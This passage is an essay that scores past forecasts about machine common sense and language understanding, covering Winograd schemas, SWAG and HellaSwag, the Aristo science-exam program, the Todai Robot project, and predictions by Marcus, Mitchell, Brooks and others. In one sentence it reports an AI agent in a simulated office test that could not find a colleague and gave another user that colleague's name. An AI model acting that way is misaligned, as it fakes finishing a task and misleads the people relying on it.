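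Kocijan and colleagues criticized the new items. By their count, 56% of the filtered sentences had lost their twin, and with it the protection against shortcuts. One sentence says that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", but it has already said which were square. Another, about a duel with knives instead of guns, is hard to follow. Still, training on this collection raised the score on the original schemas to 90%.

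The paper concedes that the results came "in contrast to our expectations and predictions" and that it was wrong to assume that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common-sense knowledge. It also denies that the winning programs could consistently reason well with common sense. This withdraws what Morgenstern and Ortiz had said in 2016 about a winner's abilities, and a critic could fairly say that the standard was changed after programs had met it.

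There is a decent defence of the researchers' forecasts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) had said that no single test could measure intelligence definitively. Programs that solved the schemas often failed to pick the correct explanation for their answers. This was good evidence about the programs of 2019 to 2022, but it is little evidence about those of 2026, which routinely explain their answers.

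### SWAG and HellaSwag

Programs solved the next test in two months. In August 2018 Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released SWAG, a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in an everyday scene. In one, a woman on a stage sits down at the piano. The right answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong answer is that she is in the crowd watching the dancers. At the time of its release, people got 88% right and the best programs about 60%.

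BERT scored 86.3% on SWAG that October. The following month, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that BERT had answered as well as people did (the article is available from Pulse as *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*). This was nearly right, since BERT's score fell between the 85% scored by a single expert and the 88% obtained by combining five people's answers. Metz also wrote, correctly, that Google had not designed BERT for the test, but Google did fine-tune it on SWAG's training questions.

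In the same report, Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's chief executive, said that BERT had passed his laboratory's test but machines were still a long way from human common sense. He also called the moment one of "explosive progress".

Zellers and colleagues soon found evidence for the first half of that statement. They gave BERT only the four possible endings, without the opening of each question, and it still chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of its score therefore did not depend on understanding the situation in the question. A program had written the wrong endings, and BERT had apparently learned to recognise that program's style.

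Their replacement, HellaSwag, came out in May 2019. They took openings from video captions and how-to articles and used a stronger language model to write several wrong endings for each. They trained BERT to distinguish the real endings from the machine-written ones, replaced the wrong endings it detected with ones that were harder for it to detect, and repeated this with newly trained copies. People then checked that the questions were still easy for humans. Longer passages helped because machine-written text became absurd to people over two or three sentences, while models still often classified it as real. People scored above 95% and the best model scored below 48%.

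Models quickly overcame most of HellaSwag's difficulty but took years to match people. RoBERTa reached 85%, a score that had looked impressive on SWAG, in July 2019, about two months after HellaSwag's release. A later system reached 94% in 2021, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023, nearly four years after the release, roughly matching the human score of 95.6%. The test also had faults of its own. In 2022 the data company Surge AI judged that 36% of a sample of the questions contained errors, such as ungrammatical or nonsensical endings. In 2025 Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the openings with meaningless filler text, and more than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same.

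Etzioni was right that a high score on SWAG did not amount to common sense. But someone can say this about any test after a machine passes it, and then no result could count against the claim that machines lack common sense. His laboratory partly answered this objection by helping to build a harder test, on which BERT did badly. Models then passed that test too, and Etzioni had not said in 2018 what would convince him that a machine had common sense.

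### Tests of 2025 and 2026

As Hinton's ten years were ending, Davis and Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, judged that much of what they had raised in 2015 was still unsolved. Davis had tested one of OpenAI's models with spatial and physical questions. Its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Davis and Marcus also cited a test in which AI agents did office work for a simulated company. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

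Davis and Marcus acknowledged that newer models no longer made GPT-3's particular mistakes, but argued that new examples kept appearing because nobody had found a robust solution. However, a list of errors doesn't give an error rate, and they did not test their questions on ordinary people, many of whom might hesitate over the one about the far side of the moon.

Results on scored tests are mixed. Models do well on Global PIQA, which a large international group of researchers released in October 2025. Models must choose the more sensible of two ways to complete a practical description. The test covers more than 100 languages, and many of the questions involve local food and customs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 93.4% that November, compared with 50% for guessing. Models scored lower in languages with little text online.

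SimpleBench consists of trick questions that most people see through. One describes someone adding ice cubes to a frying pan each minute while frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes remain after several minutes. The numbers given are a distraction, and the answer is none, because the cubes melt. Nine people averaged 84% on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% in November. At that pace, models as of December 2026 have probably matched the human average.

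In February 2026, the software company Opper asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. About four-fifths recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, and only five answered correctly ten times out of ten. But when the company had thousands of people answer the same question, nearly 30% also chose walking. The result is weak evidence because it rests on one question, and developers can train models to answer a well-known question correctly.

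The clearest failures involve vision. In June 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a test that uses pairs of short videos, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through a solid object. People were almost always right about which events could happen, while most models did no better than guessing. Hinton's argument was about language, so this result bears on his forecast only if common sense requires recognising such events by sight.

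### Scoring the forecast

The Guardian attributed to Hinton a forecast with a deadline of May 2025, and that is the version worth scoring. His quoted words alone give no date, so their timing can't be checked.

A lenient criterion is that a program does about as well as people on a test designed to measure common sense. Programs did this on the Winograd schemas in November 2019 and on HellaSwag in March 2023. Both dates fall within the decade, so the error is zero. The article's phrase "something approaching human-like capacity" favours this reading, although faults in the tests made the scores overstate what the programs knew.

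A strict criterion for common sense is that a program answers everyday questions it wasn't prepared for as reliably as an ordinary adult. Judging by SimpleBench, no model met this criterion by May 2025, and the car-wash question suggests that most still didn't in early 2026. The forecast was up to a year and a half too early if the best models of December 2026 meet it, and at least that much too early if they don't. Either error is small for a ten-year forecast, and much smaller than the error in Hinton's five-year hope for video, which was off by four years or more.

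Etzioni's "long way" forecast must also be judged by the strict criterion, because he had already rejected passing a test as proof. The threshold for undated forecasts is ten years, so his will count as misleading if machines meet that criterion before November 2028.

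## School exams and question answering

Etzioni's institute had already spent four years on another way of measuring common sense, having a program take school science exams. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen launched the institute, the Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle in 2014. Its researchers planned for the program, Aristo, to work up from fourth-grade exams, for nine- and ten-year-olds, to those for the last year of high school. This is the best-documented case from the period because the institute published Aristo's scores on the same kind of exam for years, whereas the question-answering tasks in the 2016 survey were not tied to a specific test.

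### Why science exams

Peter Clark, who managed Aristo, and his chief executive explained their reasoning in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016). They wanted a replacement for the Turing test that was easy to score, ranged from simple to very hard questions, and could not be passed with a single trick. Exams were suitable because other people had written the questions for another purpose, and a program could answer them exactly as printed.

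Some questions need little more than a dictionary, such as one asking what the movement of soil by wind or water is called. Others mislead a program that matches words, such as one asking which surface would suit a roller-skate race planned by fourth graders: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. "Gravel" often appears near "graders", because a grader is also a machine that smooths roads, and "grass" often appears near "race". Clark and Etzioni argued that to answer reliably, a program has to know that skating is best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

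Markoff (2014), in *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past*, describes Etzioni as practising a modern version of AI's original approach, in which programs reason with explicit logic. Etzioni accepted that learning from large amounts of data had worked well in limited areas, but said that AI needed "knowledge, reasoning and explanation". In an interview that month for Xconomy's *Paul Allen’s Artificial Intelligence Push, Research Grants*, he called the results of neural networks impressive and mentioned that he did not work on them.

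### Davis's objection

Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, thought exams were the wrong test. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People and Hard for Computers* (2015), he argued that the questions people find difficult are almost the opposite of those machines find difficult. Exams ask for technical terms and calculations, which are hard for students but often trivial for computers. For example, a Google search for a phrase about moving soil returned dozens of pages defining erosion. Examiners don't ask children about things every child knows, but this was the knowledge that programs lacked.

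He therefore wrote his own questions. In one, Sally's favourite cow died yesterday, and the program has to say when the cow will probably be alive again: tomorrow, within a week, within a year, within a few years, or never. In another, it has to say whether George can safely drink milk with a little bleach in it if he is careful not to swallow the bleach.

Etzioni replied in MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015) that exam questions test common sense implicitly, because a reader needs it to interpret them. Clark and Etzioni's example was a student who reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking. A reader has to know what touch and sight detect to work out that she can identify the objects' shape but not their colour. They also warned that researchers who write their own common-sense questions will test their own idea of common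 sense.

The main question is whether a machine has to answer the way a person does. A person needs to know about touch to answer the question about the bag, but a program might choose the right letter some other way. Its score would then be little evidence of knowledge about touch.

One of Davis's questions is whether any horses owned by a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive. Despite his objection, Davis said he would not be very surprised if programs could solve this kind of problem within ten years, by October 2025. Chatbots were answering such questions well before then, so the forecast was right, though it was too hedged to deserve much credit.

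### The contest of 2015 and 2016

In October 2015 the Allen Institute for AI invited anyone to build a program that could answer eighth-grade science questions, the level for 13- and 14-year-olds. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* records that 780 teams took part and 170 of them submitted a final program. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The institute's baseline, an ordinary search engine running over Wikipedia, scored 40.7%.

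The organisers gave the teams 2,500 questions for training and kept 2,583 for the final score. They hid the final questions among thousands of artificial ones to stop teams from cheating by answering them by hand. When the contest closed in February 2016, the top three programs had 59.31%, 58.34% and 58.26% right.

The winner, Chaim Linhart of Israel, used search and some statistics about how people write exams. His program searched study guides, quiz websites, open textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched the question together with each option. He estimated that these searches alone could answer 55% of the questions correctly. The program gained a few more percentage points from the form of the question, such as the length of each option, whether the options were numbers, and whether one of them was "none of the above". Linhart fed different subsets of these features to 15 models, each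 a collection of small decision trees built to correct one another's errors, and took a weighted average of their predictions.

All three winning teams said that the key to scores of 80% and higher would be a deeper, semantic level of reasoning with scientific knowledge, but they gave no date for reaching such scores. The organisers agreed, and listed questions that all three programs had got wrong, including one on what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the planet's history. One of the wrong options, that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is true but has nothing to do with earthquakes.

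The computer scientist Daniel Lemire was more optimistic. In *How close are AI systems to human-level intelligence?* (April 2016), he wrote that it did not seem far-fetched for people to "soon" build software that could ace eighth-grade science tests. He also noticed gaps in the contest's design, since the institute did not seem to have set a passing threshold in advance and had not reported how many people would score below 59%.

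### How Aristo passed 90%

In September 2019 the institute announced that Aristo had correctly answered 91.6% of the eighth-grade questions and 83.5% of the twelfth-grade ones. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes eight programs, called solvers, that each try to answer the question independently. Aristo then combines their scores.

The older solvers resemble the programs in the contest. One sends the question and each option to a search engine and picks the option with the best match. Another measures how strongly the words of the question and the option are associated:

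PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of two phrases, and p(x, y) is how often they occur together. The value is zero if they occur together only as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the association gets stronger. TupleInference is the closest to the reasoning Etzioni had in mind in 2014. It breaks sentences into simple facts, such as "Moon orbits planets", and searches for the chain of facts that best connects the question to an option.

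Two of the newer solvers use the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. For each option, the solver retrieves relevant sentences from a collection of text and places them before the question and the option. The model then gives the whole string a single score, and the solver chooses the option with the highest score. The team had fine-tuned the models on general reading-comprehension questions and then on several thousand science questions.

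Clark and colleagues ran most of the solvers separately on the same unseen questions, which helps show where the gain came from. The scores below are rounded percentages.

| Solver | Eighth grade | Twelfth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 67 | 41 |
| Word association (PMI) | 69 | 47 |
| Links through scientific terms (ACME) | 68 | 42 |
| Chains of simple facts (TupleInference) | 61 | 35 |
| Combined judgements of whether texts imply the answer (Multee) | 69 | 56 |
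| BERT with retrieved text | 87 | 75 |
| RoBERTa with retrieved text | 88 | 82 |
| Full Aristo system | 92 | 84 |

RoBERTa with retrieved text would have come close to the headline result on its own. The other solvers added about three points on the eighth-grade questions and one on the twelfth-grade questions.

Comparing 91.6% with the contest's 59.31% exaggerates the improvement, because the questions were different. The contest used questions licensed from private companies, while Aristo's headline scores are for the New York Regents exams, which the state sets. MIT Technology Review reported that Aristo scored 63% on eighth-grade questions in September 2015, before the contest began. Its score then rose to 72.2% and 73.1% before reaching 91.6%. The fairest measure of what pretraining added is therefore about 18 points. Before that final rise, Aristo had gained about 37 points from its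 2014 score of 36.4%, according to the record Clark and colleagues published, but only about 10 of those points came after September 2015.

The eighth-grade test set had only 119 questions, of which Aristo got 109 right, so chance alone could move the score by about five points either way. But Clark and colleagues also tested Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in their collection, and it averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade papers. To check for giveaways in the wording, they gave a version of the RoBERTa solver the answer options without the questions. It got only 38% right over all the test sets, about half of what BERT had scored on SWAG from the endings alone.

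### What the test left out

Aristo was tested only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the questions on the eighth-grade exam. Roughly 70% of the exam's questions involve a diagram, and about half require a written answer. Clark told GeekWire in September 2019 that Aristo could handle diagrams of food chains but not maps or bar charts. It also had difficulty predicting what would happen if someone pulled the leaves off a plant, because the answer required reasoning about a situation that no text described.

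Further tests by Clark and colleagues support Davis's objection. They gave Aristo, which had earned an A in eighth-grade science, short made-up passages on skills it had not trained for. When asked which of four people described in a passage was not tall, Aristo was right 94% of the time. But it was right only 6% of the time when asked how many objects someone was holding, for example after Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and then got some milk. That is worse than guessing, because Aristo tended to choose "three", which was almost never correct.

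Davis had also predicted that the public would think a program that passed a test was as intelligent as a person who passed it. The Week's headline, "Artificial intelligence is now as smart as an 8th grader", matched his prediction, although the article quotes a Microsoft researcher, Jingjing Liu, warning against comparing Aristo with students who can reason.

Davis's argument applies much less to the models of 2026, which take exams with diagrams, write out their answers and handle questions like the one about the cow. He was right about what a high exam score implied in 2019 and right that the abilities he cared about would need separate tests.

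### Whether it took deeper reasoning

Aristo scored above 80% without methods that people in 2016 would have called reasoning with scientific knowledge. TupleInference, the solver closest to that kind of reasoning, had the lowest score in both grades. If the contest winners meant that someone would have to build explicit reasoning into the program, their forecast failed within four years.

Their wording allows a weaker reading, in which a program would have to respond to a question's meaning and not just match words. There is some evidence that the language models did this. Clark and colleagues tested Aristo on pairs of questions in which changing one word, such as "negative" to "positive", reverses the answer. Aristo got both questions right in 67.1% of the pairs, while guessing would get 25%. It had not trained on those pairs, so it presumably learned the skill from pretraining and other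 exam questions.

Clark and colleagues examined 30 questions that Aristo's RoBERTa solver got wrong. In 17 of them, the search had found no sentence that supported the right answer. The solver had good support but still chose wrongly in only four. For example, Aristo missed a question on how eagles differ from pelicans because no sentence in its collection compared the two. It also missed a question on how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth. It had found several sentences giving 27.3 days, but the correct option was 30 days, and it chose 365. Aristo was very good at recognising an answer in a sentence that expressed it differently, but much worse at combining two sentences.

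The winners were right that word matching was near its limit, since none of the older solvers reached 70% alone. But they were wrong about what would replace it, if "deeper" meant what they and the organisers most likely intended. On a looser reading of "deeper", the prediction deserves little credit because almost any method that worked could count.

Clark and Etzioni were more cautious in early 2016. They wrote that some people might claim existing data-driven techniques were enough, given more data and computing power, and that this would be "a startling result" if true. Later progress also required a new technique, the transformer, but most of the remaining improvement came from more data and computing power. Etzioni had been more definite in a 2015 talk, *The Future of AI*, where a slide put the ceiling for "shallow" language processing on elementary science questions below 60%. By 2019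 Aristo's plain search solver scored 64% on the fourth-grade exam, so that ceiling was slightly too low even for the old methods.

### Forecasts with dates

When the result came out, Etzioni told GeekWire, "Even a year ago, no one would have anticipated such rapid progress". In September 2018, a year earlier, BERT was a month from release and Aristo's score had barely changed between its last two measurements. Anyone extending that trend would have expected a score in the mid-seventies. His remark plausibly describes the mood at the institute, but it is a recollection, so it can't be scored as a forecast. "No one" is also too strong, since Lemire had expected a program to ace such tests soon. If multiple-choice questions without diagrams count, his forecast came true in under three and a half years, within the ten years allowed for undated forecasts.

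Etzioni does not seem to have predicted when an AI would pass the eighth-grade exam. His institute and his colleague Clark gave dates for related goals, but those dates were too early.

The institute's GeoS program solved geometry questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, about as well as an average student. The University of Washington's announcement, *AI system solves SAT geometry questions as well as average human test* (2015), gave the next goal as solving the full set of SAT maths questions within three years, by September 2018. Nobody had reported doing this by then. Programs of the time handled geometry and some algebra, but largely could not solve questions set in real-world situations. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT maths. If that counts as solving the test, the error is about −4.5 years.

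Clark's forecast was for the easiest exams, the fourth-grade tests. In about 2016, Seattle Weekly's *Is A.I. Smarter Than a Fifth Grader?* reported that Aristo was averaging 49 out of 100 on them and that Clark thought it could reach the pass mark of 65 sometime in 2017. He must have meant the whole exam, because Aristo already scored about 75% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

In 2019, Aristo probably still fell short of the 65 points needed to pass the fourth-grade exam. Multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up about 45% of the exam, and Aristo answered 89.9% of them correctly. Questions with diagrams make up another 25%, and Aristo's last reported score on those, in 2015, was 45%. If all questions carry equal marks, Aristo would have earned 0.45 × 89.9 + 0.25 × 45 ≈ 52 points from these two parts, and it would have needed 13 more from diagram questions or written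 answers. GPT-4 was the first widely known model that could read diagrams and write good answers, so a pass probably became possible in 2023, about six years later than Clark expected.

The people building these systems were therefore too optimistic about complete exams and then surprised by how quickly systems solved the text-only part. Complete exams required several abilities at once, so systems could not pass them until the slowest of those abilities had developed. On the text-only part, pretraining raised the score by about 18 points just after it had almost stopped rising.

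One of the institute's forecasts runs to 2035. In September 2015 the institute wrote in Wired that AI would be able to read and understand scientific text in 20 years' time, and Etzioni repeated this in his talk. Whether the forecast proves right may well depend on what "understand" means.

### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, set target dates for her Todai Robot project when it began in 2011. The project, named after the Japanese abbreviation for the University of Tokyo, aimed to get a high score on the national multiple-choice test for university applicants by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam by 2021. The second goal was far more ambitious than Aristo's, because applicants to the university also have to write out mathematical solutions and short essays.

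The project used a separate program for each subject, and for some subjects people reworded or annotated the questions first. On mock versions of the national test, the programs scored 511 points out of 950 in 2015 and 525 in 2016. These scores were above the average applicant's and high enough for many Japanese universities, but well below what the University of Tokyo's entrants usually get. The programs did well in mathematics, but their weaker results in English and Japanese lowered the total.

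In November 2016 the project gave up on getting into the University of Tokyo. Arai explained to the Japanese news agency Kyodo that AI was not good at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning. The programs' slow improvement supported the decision, since they had gained 14 points in a year and at that rate would have needed decades to reach the standard for admission.

Programs quickly got better at reading once pretraining arrived. In 2016 the project's English program scored 95 out of 200 on the written English paper of a mock national test. In 2019 a team led by the telecommunications company NTT, which had worked on English for the project, used a pretrained model to score 185 on that year's real paper. English had been one of the subjects holding the project back, and the NTT result came within three years of Arai's announcement.

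Machines took longer to pass the university's own exam. In 2025 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave that year's paper to OpenAI's o1, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a chain of cram schools, marked the answers. o1 scored above the pass mark. Because the exam was new, the answers could not have been in o1's training data. On the national test of January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got more than 90% of the marks, with full marks in several subjects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a machine can almost certainly pass now.

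Arai's original target of 2021 was about four years too early, much like the institute's target for SAT maths. Her decision to stop is harder to judge. She was right that the techniques of 2016 would not get a program into the University of Tokyo, and no program is known to have passed by 2021. But anyone who concluded from her announcement that success was a long way off was wrong, because a program passed less than nine years later.

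## Predictions that machines would still not really understand

Arai's project aimed to pass a real exam, so anyone could check whether it had succeeded. Other sceptics of the period predicted that it would be a long time before machines thought or truly understood what they read. They rarely gave a date, and some argued that a good test score would not show that a machine did either.

### Three claims that often come together

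Sceptical articles from these years tend to mix three claims. The first, that current systems fail at some task, is not a prediction. The second is that the approach behind those systems will stall, so that more data and larger networks will not fix the failures. Later systems can refute this forecast. The third is that a machine could do well on tests without understanding anything. Test scores alone can't refute that, so it needs to be judged as an argument, partly about what "understand" means.

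The wording usually shows whether a sentence is a report on the present or a forecast. "Thus far" indicates a report, while "unless" and "will require" indicate a forecast. "Nowhere near" is harder to classify, because it describes the present but readers reasonably take it to mean that the thing won't happen soon. A scorer can treat such phrases as undated forecasts, with the usual ten-year threshold, and check them against the tasks the sceptic named at the time. If the sceptic names a harder task after a machine has done the original one, that counts as a new forecast.

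### Tasks that Marcus said no machine could do

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, saw no obstacle in principle but thought the hype was far ahead of reality, and he listed several things that machines could not do. A year later, Marcus (2016), in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, wrote that the field was "nowhere near" a system that could summarise an article in a way the reader would trust.

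| Task | Named in | First demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an eighth-grade science exam | 2015 | 2019 for multiple-choice questions without diagrams, probably 2023 for a whole exam |
| Write an essay good enough for a freshman composition class | 2015 | Probably 2023 |
| Answer basic questions about a text it has just translated | 2015 | 2022 |
| Plan a decent military campaign from what the web says about war | 2015 | No agreed test |
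| Summarise an article reliably enough to trust | 2016 | Depends on the failure rate allowed |

The date for the essay is approximate. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored only 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English language and composition. American colleges often accept that exam in place of a freshman course, but normally require at least a 3. GPT-4 did better when Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted its answers to undergraduate psychology exams without telling the markers. The markers flagged only 6% of the submissions and on average gave GPT-4's answers higher grades than those of real students.

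Machines did at least three of these tasks within ten years, so "anytime soon" was misleading about the tasks. But Marcus never said that a machine that did them would be thinking. He offered them as evidence of how far away thinking machines were. That evidence no longer holds, though his conclusion may still be right.

His remark about summaries has held up better. By the end of 2022, models were producing readable summaries of almost any article, which is hard to reconcile with "nowhere near". However, in 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals or with summaries by people. The machine summaries were nearly five times as likely as the human ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Summarising was demonstrated well before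 the ten years ended in May 2026, but it was probably still not reliable in use by then.

Marcus's reasons were more specific than his timing, and less accurate. In 2015 he considered three routes to thinking machines: faster computers, better learning algorithms with more data, or finding out what evolution built into the human brain. He thought the last was the most promising. In 2016 he argued that data would not be enough for language. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, needed labelled examples, and he said only a linguist could label a sentence with its meaning, which was expensive. Pretraining, which needs no labels, removed this obstacle within about two years.

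He also warned that people might give up on AI again if, ten years on, it worked much better but they still couldn't trust it. That is a fair description of AI in 2026, and people have not given up on it, though he said only that they might.

### Whether deep learning would stall

In January 2018, nine months before BERT, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten challenges, but began most of them with "deep learning thus far", so those describe its limits at the time rather than predict its future.

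Marcus said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a new concept from a definition, as people can. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 know at once whether they have any. Marcus was right at the time, but by 2020 OpenAI's researchers could give GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and usually get back a sentence that used it properly, even though nobody had added a mechanism for definitions.

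Another challenge was sentence structure. Marcus argued that networks treat a sentence as a flat sequence of words, and so could not represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". McCoy et al. (2023) later examined text written by GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and found that the model could combine familiar parts in new ways and that its grammar was usually sound, but that it contradicted itself or made some other error of meaning fairly often. Sentence structure was therefore not the obstacle Marcus had predicted, but the errors of meaning were much as he had described.

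Marcus's firmest claim was that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. Only a general intelligence built without such techniques could refute this, so progress in language models doesn't settle it. In 2025 he argued that models which write and run code had vindicated him, since running code is the kind of explicit symbol handling he had recommended. His argument has some merit, but language models had already overcome many of the failures on his lists by the time such tools became common.

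Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar forecast in a November 2018 New York Times essay, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019). She argued that machines lacked humanlike understanding, which made them unreliable. For example, Google Translate rendered "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as the French word for a writing pen. She thought progress would "likely require a step backward", away from ever bigger networks and data collections and towards the study of intelligence itself.

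The field did the opposite, and most of her examples about language stopped being difficult. Her broader point about fragility has lasted longer. She noted Jia and Liang's finding that irrelevant text at the end of a document could fool reading programs. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues roughly tripled the error rate of DeepSeek's R1 model by adding irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems, such as that cats sleep for most of their lives. But R1's error rate had started very low, whereas the reading programs of 2017 lost more than half of their average score.

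Mitchell was also "certain" that two optimistic predictions, each with a rough deadline, would fall short. Mark Zuckerberg had said in November 2015 that Facebook's AI would be better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. Shane Legg of DeepMind had predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Zuckerberg's ten years ended in November 2025, when models still failed at judging which events in a video were physically possible, so Mitchell was right about his prediction. She was probably right about Legg's too, if "human-level" means matching people at every mental task. If she was right about both and "certain" is taken as 100%, her Brier score for the pair is a perfect 0.

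### "Forever resemble GPT-2"

Marcus told The New York Times in November 2018 that the new language models were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose". His forecast and Etzioni's, from the same article, both reach the ten-year threshold in November 2028, but the word "truly" will make Marcus's hard to judge.

He was clearer about GPT-2. In December 2019 he presented sentences for it to continue. In one, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 had to say where the clothes were. It answered "my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but they were wrong.

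Two months later, Marcus (2020) based a forecast on these failures in *The Next Decade in AI*. He argued that to know where the clothes are, a system needs an internal model of the situation that it updates as the story goes on. He predicted that systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reasoned with detailed internal models of the world. He accepted that larger data sets had some value but thought the field needed a more fundamental rethink.

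When GPT-3 appeared, Marcus and Davis (2020) asked it the same question about the clothes, and it replied, "I have a lot of clothes." Reusing the question was good practice. The rest of their trial was less informative because they had tried their questions on a game powered by GPT-3 and dropped those it answered sensibly. They acknowledged this and said the questions were not a representative sample.

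Current models answer questions like these easily. If by an internal model Marcus meant one that engineers build in, his forecast failed within about three years, since GPT-4 tracked such situations without one. If he also counted models that a network learns from text, the forecast could still be true, but it would give no reason to expect larger networks to fail. The first reading seems closer to what he meant, because he complained that GPT-2 had no "explicit" models and proposed building systems that did.

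Marcus's later tests, such as understanding films and new novels, are harder than the ones he named in 2015 and 2019. Setting harder tests can be fair, but each one should be scored separately. His bet with Brundage specifies ten tasks and a deadline, which leaves little room to change the test afterwards.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marked some "NET" (no earlier than) a given year and others "BY" a given year. A prediction with only a NET date can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, because it sets no deadline.

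Brooks predicted the "Emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that it would be something somebody was already working on and had published papers about. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this prediction as correct. He says that large language models became the next big thing in 2023 and that the key paper, on the transformer, dates from 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

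Language models are deep learning, but that counts against Brooks's prediction less than it might seem to, because he had explained the entry in January 2018. A commenter whom he addressed as Yann wrote that the general idea of deep learning would not go away, just as the idea of a heat engine had outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he had not meant that deep learning would disappear. He expected a new "poster child" for AI that applicants to graduate school would mention more often. He also told the writer Martin Ford, in an interview printed by Luckbox, that in ten years "the hot thing will not be deep learning". He called it the "go to hot topic" again in his 2022 update, which New Savanna (2022) excerpts.

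The error is zero if we accept that explanation. Judged by the entry's wording alone, the prediction had not come true by December 2026, because nothing had replaced deep learning, but it has another year to run. Either way, Brooks deserves little credit for forecasting the method, because almost any new fashion would have fitted his prediction. He was also slow to recognise the one that arrived. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he said that people were wrong to see ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed.

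His entry on conversation is more useful because it describes an ability. He had in mind a conversational agent that keeps track of context over a long period and whose replies don't soon become predictable and repetitive. He predicted a lab demo no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met the second condition but not the first, since it could remember only the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote, "I was too optimistic". He thinks such an agent needs a memory of past episodes and probably a model that keeps updating itself.

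This looks too harsh on his own forecast. OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and from April 2025 the program could draw on a user's past conversations. That is long-term context in the ordinary sense, and it arrived in the year he named. In 2026 he also wrote of an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which the 2018 entry does not mention. Some evidence does support him, though. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on tasks, giving the instructions either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mainly because the models became less consistent.

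In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks retired his long tables and added no new comment to the entry on conversation. He also explained "hemming and hawing", a category he had added in early 2025 for things that seem to have happened but are not what people originally expected. His example is driverless taxis that rely on remote human helpers. The category is reasonable there, but a forecaster who scores himself could use it to reject almost any inconvenient success.

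In his original post of January 2018, Brooks also predicted, without giving a date, that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time", meaning separate systems for separate jobs. This was misleading for language, because a single model could attempt most language tasks by 2020, but it has held up for robots, the main subject of his list. He also predicted that before 2050 no robot would understand people the way a six-year-old does. That prediction is still open, and there is no agreed test for it.

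### Bender and Koller's octopus

The sceptics discussed so far mostly argued from failures. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued instead that a certain kind of training could never produce understanding, however well a system performed. The paper came out just after the period covered here, but it contains the most careful version of the claim.

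They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intentions that people can use them to communicate, then meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

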